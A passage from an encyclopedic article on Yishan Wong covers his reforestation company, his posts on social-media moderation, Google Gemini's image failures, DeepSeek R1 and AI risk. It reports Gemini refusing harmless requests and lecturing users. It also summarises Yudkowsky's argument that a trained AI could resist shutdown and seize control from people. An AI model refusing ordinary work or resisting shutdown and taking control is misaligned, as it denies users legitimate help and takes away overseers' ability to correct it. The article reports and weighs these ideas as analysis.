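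Jad Daley, former head of the conservation group American Forests, became Terraformation's president in November 2025 to find partners and raise money from charities, governments and companies. Wong was still chief executive in January 2026, while writing long posts about AI. Terraformation now describes itself as combining nonprofit and commercial work. Donations can pay for training and for forests that may never earn a return, and investors can back projects that have credits to sell.

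### Scientific objections

Many scientists think the early estimates were too high. In *The global tree restoration potential* (2019), Bastin and colleagues at ETH Zurich found room for 0.9 billion more hectares of forest. They calculated that this forest, once mature, would store over 200 billion tonnes of carbon and could cut atmospheric carbon by about 25 percent, a little less than Wong's 30 percent. The university said in its press release that trees could offset two thirds of the man-made increase in CO2, and in *Can planting trees save our climate?*, Stefan (2019) attributes most of the media attention to that statement.

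The study counted land outside farms and cities, but the landowners may not want trees there. Wong estimated that 1 to 1.5 billion acres have enough rain, which is only about half the study's area. At the study's figure for carbon per acre, that land would hold 90 to 135 billion tonnes of carbon. Terraformation has also reduced its claim. Wong had spoken of storing 30 percent of all the carbon in the air, but in 2025 the company spoke of storing over 30 percent of the world's "excess" carbon, meaning the part people have added.

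Christopher Still, who co-wrote Oregon State University's *Planting a trillion trees will not halt climate change*, thinks reforestation can help only in certain regions and with safeguards for biodiversity, water and local people. Terraformation's projects use native species and local partners. Wong agrees that trees cannot replace emission cuts, and jokes that every cut leaves fewer trees to plant.

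In 2023, Bill Gates called the idea that tree planting is a key climate solution "complete nonsense". In *Reddit's ex-CEO*, Wong answered the common complaint that trees are too slow by pointing out that they absorb carbon fastest in their first couple of decades. But a new forest takes a long time to resemble an old one. On a Chinese riverbank planted with native trees in 2003, diversity and biomass after 20 years were 19 to 30 percent of a nearby rainforest's, according to Hindustan Times' *In 2003, China planted native tree patches along a degraded riverbank* (2026). Growth also levels off eventually. The 200 billion tonnes of carbon in the ETH estimate equal about 730 billion tonnes of CO2, or 18 years of emissions at the 2017 rate.

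Holl calls tree planting a "short-term carbon" solution, because trees die, burn or are logged, releasing the carbon they stored. Terraformation addresses this risk partly through a buffer pool, to which Verra requires each project to contribute a share of its credits. If a fire destroys a forest, credits from the pool replace the lost ones. This protects the buyer, but it protects the climate only if the pool is large enough to cover all the losses. The company also promises to replant, though it lists the durability of its Colombian and Ghanaian projects as only 40 years. To prevent felling, Wong proposes local ownership, and the Cameroonian project pays communities to look after the forest.

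Credits can also reward forests that would have grown anyway, in which case the buyer has offset nothing. Bloomberg notes that offset projects have repeatedly delivered less than expected, and the Swedish Energy Agency's *Voluntary carbon markets in Sweden* reports that worries about quality have driven some buyers away. Terraformation relies on outside checks to assess its projects. Grupo Argos reports that Sylvera praised the Colombian project's additionality, meaning carbon storage that would not have happened without the project. Additionality is easier to establish on land like the Hawaiian pilot site, where the forest has not returned since the loggers and cattle came, than near surviving forest, where seed can blow in and trees often come back unaided.

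## Long posts on X about social networks and AI

In April 2022 Elon Musk offered about $43 billion for Twitter, saying that the site should allow more free speech. Wong responded with a thread, a series of linked posts, in which he predicted that Musk was "in for a world of pain". Business Insider described the thread as viral. Musk replied, calling it a "novella of a thread" and saying that Twitter was long overdue for a way to post longer texts.

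### Why large networks remove posts

Wong thought that Musk's idea of free speech came from what he called the "Old Internet", the smaller web of the 1990s and early 2000s. In those years, the people who wanted to censor the web were mostly religious conservatives. By 2022 nearly everyone was online, and the left and the right each wanted to silence the other, so an owner who defended free speech would oppose both.

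The thread's main claim is that anyone who runs a large enough network "will be FORCED to censor things". Wong blamed this on putting huge numbers of people who disagree in one place. They fight, some fights turn into harassment, and other users leave. He did not blame governments, or think it mattered whether an idea was true or false. When staff remove a post, its author concludes that the company has taken the other side. According to Wong, the staff mostly want the fighting to stop so they can get back to building the site.

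Enforcement also produces many errors, which helps explain why both sides feel persecuted. As an invented example, suppose a network removes a million posts a week and 2 percent of those removals, or 20,000, are mistakes. If the mistakes fall evenly, each side can collect 10,000 real examples of unfair treatment every week and will seldom see the other side's. At this scale, even a careful and neutral company would look biased to almost everyone.

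The objection to Wong's view is that Twitter may really have been biased. Upcarta, a site that collects posts and links, carries a reply from someone who agreed with Wong about the pain but thought he was wrong to treat the two sides as equally keen to ban each other. The writer, who had spent millions supporting Democrats over several elections, saw far more appetite for banning the right among the elite, and inside Twitter in particular.

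Techdirt's *No, Twitter Doesn’t Want To ‘Censor’ Anyone* takes Wong's side but contains some support for both views. It quotes a Washington Post profile of Vijaya Gadde, then Twitter's top lawyer and head of its moderation policy. Gadde's colleagues, who were hardly neutral, told the Post that politics did not motivate her work. The Post also reported that Twitter's measures had disproportionately affected right-leaning accounts.

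Neutral enforcement could produce that imbalance if right-leaning accounts broke the rules more often. But the rules themselves can favor one side, even if staff apply them perfectly. Wong's account is weakest on this point because it deals mainly with enforcement.

Techdirt's defense also undercuts Wong's claim that the causes of censorship were purely operational. Twitter's limits on coronavirus misinformation had little to do with stopping fights, and Techdirt itself describes them as "a basic moral stance on how to help the public stay alive." Such a stance may be a good one, but it requires a company to judge which claims are false, which Wong said platforms were not doing. Gadde had resisted that role in 2018, saying that Twitter should not be in the position of verifying truth.

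Platforms can also label a post instead of removing it. Gadde's team developed warning labels that covered a post until the reader chose to open it, and Twitter used one on a post by President Trump in May 2020. A label is milder than Wong's word "censor" suggests, because the post stays available. But the platform still has to make a decision about the post, and Trump's supporters objected to the label much as they would have objected to a removal.

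Musk completed the purchase in October 2022. In November he said he would leave up an account that tracked his private jet, but in December Twitter suspended it, along with several journalists who had covered the story. This fits Wong's prediction that a free-speech owner would end up removing things, but not his reason for it. Wong expected quarrels between crowds of users to lead to removals, whereas this quarrel was between Musk and the people he suspended.

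Wong had also predicted that the job would damage Musk's psyche, as he thought it had probably damaged that of Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and former chief executive, and that it would distract Musk from Tesla and SpaceX, which Wong considered the worst result for humanity. Both predictions rest on a guess about Musk's mind, though Wong knew from his time at Reddit how running a social network can affect a person.

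In another thread, in November 2022, Wong used spam to explain moderation. Almost everyone accepts that a site should remove spam, though most of it is legal and it rarely expresses a view that anyone wants to suppress. Sites remove it because it buries the posts that people came to read. Wong therefore described moderation as a signal-to-noise problem, in which staff look more at behavior, such as posting the same thing repeatedly, than at opinions. On this view, a moderator could spot much of the trouble even in a language they could not read.

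The comparison works well for repetition and pile-ons, but less well for a single calm post that contains a dangerous falsehood or a private address, because the harm there comes from the content.

### Gemini's pictures

In February 2024 Wong wrote about Gemini, Google's chatbot. Gemini is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and could also produce pictures. Users found that it drew America's Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of color. When they asked for pictures of white people, it often refused and lectured them, but it readily drew people of other races. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

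Most of the argument was about politics. Musk and others called Google "woke", while some critics were more upset to see people of color in Nazi uniform. Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says* (2024) reported that Wong thought both groups had missed a "much, MUCH bigger problem". He thought the problem was that one of the world's most capable AI companies had given an LLM instructions and got results it had not foreseen.

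Wong saw this as a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Wong used the word to ask whether someone can give an AI an instruction and have it do that and nothing else, though people often take it to be about moral values. Google had presumably tested Gemini and been satisfied, but had not thought to request pictures of Nazis. Wong argued that if developers cannot predict what a chatbot will do with an instruction about pictures, they are nowhere near ready to control something much more powerful.

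Wong took one illustration from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots obey three laws that require them to protect people, follow orders and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. The robots often do something alarming that turns out to follow the laws correctly. Later they work out a "Zeroth Law" about humanity as a whole and, in Wong's summary, conclude that they should irradiate the Earth so that people will leave and settle the galaxy.

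Wong's other example came from his own field, climate change. He thought it would be very dangerous to tell a powerful AI to solve it, because some people already say there are too many humans, and the AI might take the quickest route to having fewer. Neither example is evidence, and Asimov wrote his laws so that they would go wrong in interesting ways.

Google gave a more ordinary explanation. Image generators learn from images in which white people are overrepresented, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. It said this tuning had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had gradually become much more cautious than intended and begun to refuse harmless requests.

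The historical pictures fit Google's explanation better than Wong's. Google wanted variety and the system supplied it. An employee who tried a few historical requests before the launch could have seen the problem. Google may also have preferred to err in this direction, because pictures full of racial stereotypes would have brought worse complaints. Careless testing is a fault, but a company can correct it without any advance in alignment.

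The refusals fit Wong's argument better, because by Google's account nobody asked for that much caution and it emerged during development. The repair also took longer than Google expected. It planned to restore pictures of people within weeks but did not begin to do so until late August, which may show that the problem was hard, or only that Google had become nervous. "Poor tuning" and "we cannot yet control it" are overlapping explanations, since tuning is one of the main ways developers control these systems.

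In May 2024 Wong wrote that companies were shipping worse products to compete on AI. If that is true of Gemini, haste explains part of what went wrong, and the limits of alignment explain somewhat less than they otherwise would.

### DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a leading American model, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost less than $6 million. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, about $600 billion, in one day because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of its chips.

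The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Wong thought a better comparison was Google in about 2004, when outsiders began to realize how much it could do with large numbers of cheap, ordinary computers. The Soviet Union had not told the Americans how to build its rocket, but Google described its methods in papers, and other companies learned from them. DeepSeek also published a paper along with its model, so its rivals could start work at once.

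Wong also thought that people had overreacted because the company was Chinese. He believed that if a university laboratory in the American Midwest, short of new chips, had found the same savings, the industry would have called it good news for AI and copied the method. He expected US companies to copy it within three to six months.

A year later, Siegler (2026) largely agreed in *DeepSought* that the shock had been exaggerated. Nvidia's shares recovered most of the loss within a couple of weeks, and Nvidia later became the first company worth $5 trillion. DeepSeek's app, briefly the most popular in the US App Store, had dropped out of the top 500. Siegler still defends the Sputnik comparison if people take it literally, because the United States was already close to reaching space in 1957 and Sputnik mostly made it hurry.

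That is a fair point against Wong. His comparison of DeepSeek with Google also has a weakness, because Google was already ahead of its rivals in 2004 and stayed ahead for years after explaining its methods, while DeepSeek was catching up. Siegler thinks DeepSeek's lasting effect was to help China take the lead in models that anyone can download.

The forecast about copying is difficult to check. Wong's period ran from late April to late July 2025, and in June OpenAI cut the price of o3, its main reasoning model, by 80 percent. But prices can fall without costs falling, and US companies rarely publish what they spend on training. They might also have made the savings without DeepSeek. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs. Amodei was running a competitor of DeepSeek, but AI had been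 getting cheaper quickly before V3.

So Wong was probably right that US models would soon be cheaper, but copying may have had little to do with it. Nvidia's recovery shows that US companies did not spend less, even though his forecast could be read to imply they would.

### AI risk

That same January, Wong wrote of having heard no cogent rebuttal to the "doomer" argument, and named Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of it. Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, argues that AI much smarter than people, built with anything like present methods, would probably destroy humanity. Wong had already written during the Gemini affair that Yudkowsky had a strong point. However, having heard no good reply to an argument is not quite the same as accepting it, and the remark doesn't indicate how likely Wong thinks the disaster is.

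Yudkowsky argues that an AI may end up with goals its developers did not want, because they make it by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well in training, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. The goals that lead to good scores may differ from the intended ones, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so the system would have a reason to take control from people, and he argues that it would succeed if it were much smarter than they are. Developers would also have to get the goals right the first time, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake.

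Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with that title should be full of evidence for its claim, and is not. Their more serious charge, made in their own title, is that the case is unfalsifiable. If an AI behaves well today, a believer can say that it is not yet powerful enough to do otherwise, so it is hard to name anything that could count against the argument before the disaster happens.

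The three authors run Mechanize, which works to automate jobs, and they open by saying that their critics think this work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it. Yudkowsky's side can reply that nobody could have direct evidence about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and that the separate steps can be tested on existing machines.

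Wong used Gemini in this way, as evidence that training gives developers something other than what they wanted. The example supports that step of Yudkowsky's argument reasonably well. It is much weaker evidence for the other steps, because Gemini was not trying to gain anything and Google could turn the feature off as soon as people complained. Wong answered that there might be only one chance with a more powerful system, but an embarrassing failure that was quickly noticed cannot confirm that part of the argument.

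### A forecast for 2027

In January 2026 Wong predicted that in 2027 US laboratories would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. His date looked less bold by the end of the year. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which all the authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a good deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

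Ege Erdil, who wrote the reply to Yudkowsky with two others, still expected a longer wait than Wong did. In a debate that same month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve so fast that it surpassed every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. Surpassing every expert is harder than matching people at most intellectual work, and full automation also includes physical jobs, so Wong could be right about 2027 and Erdil about 2040.
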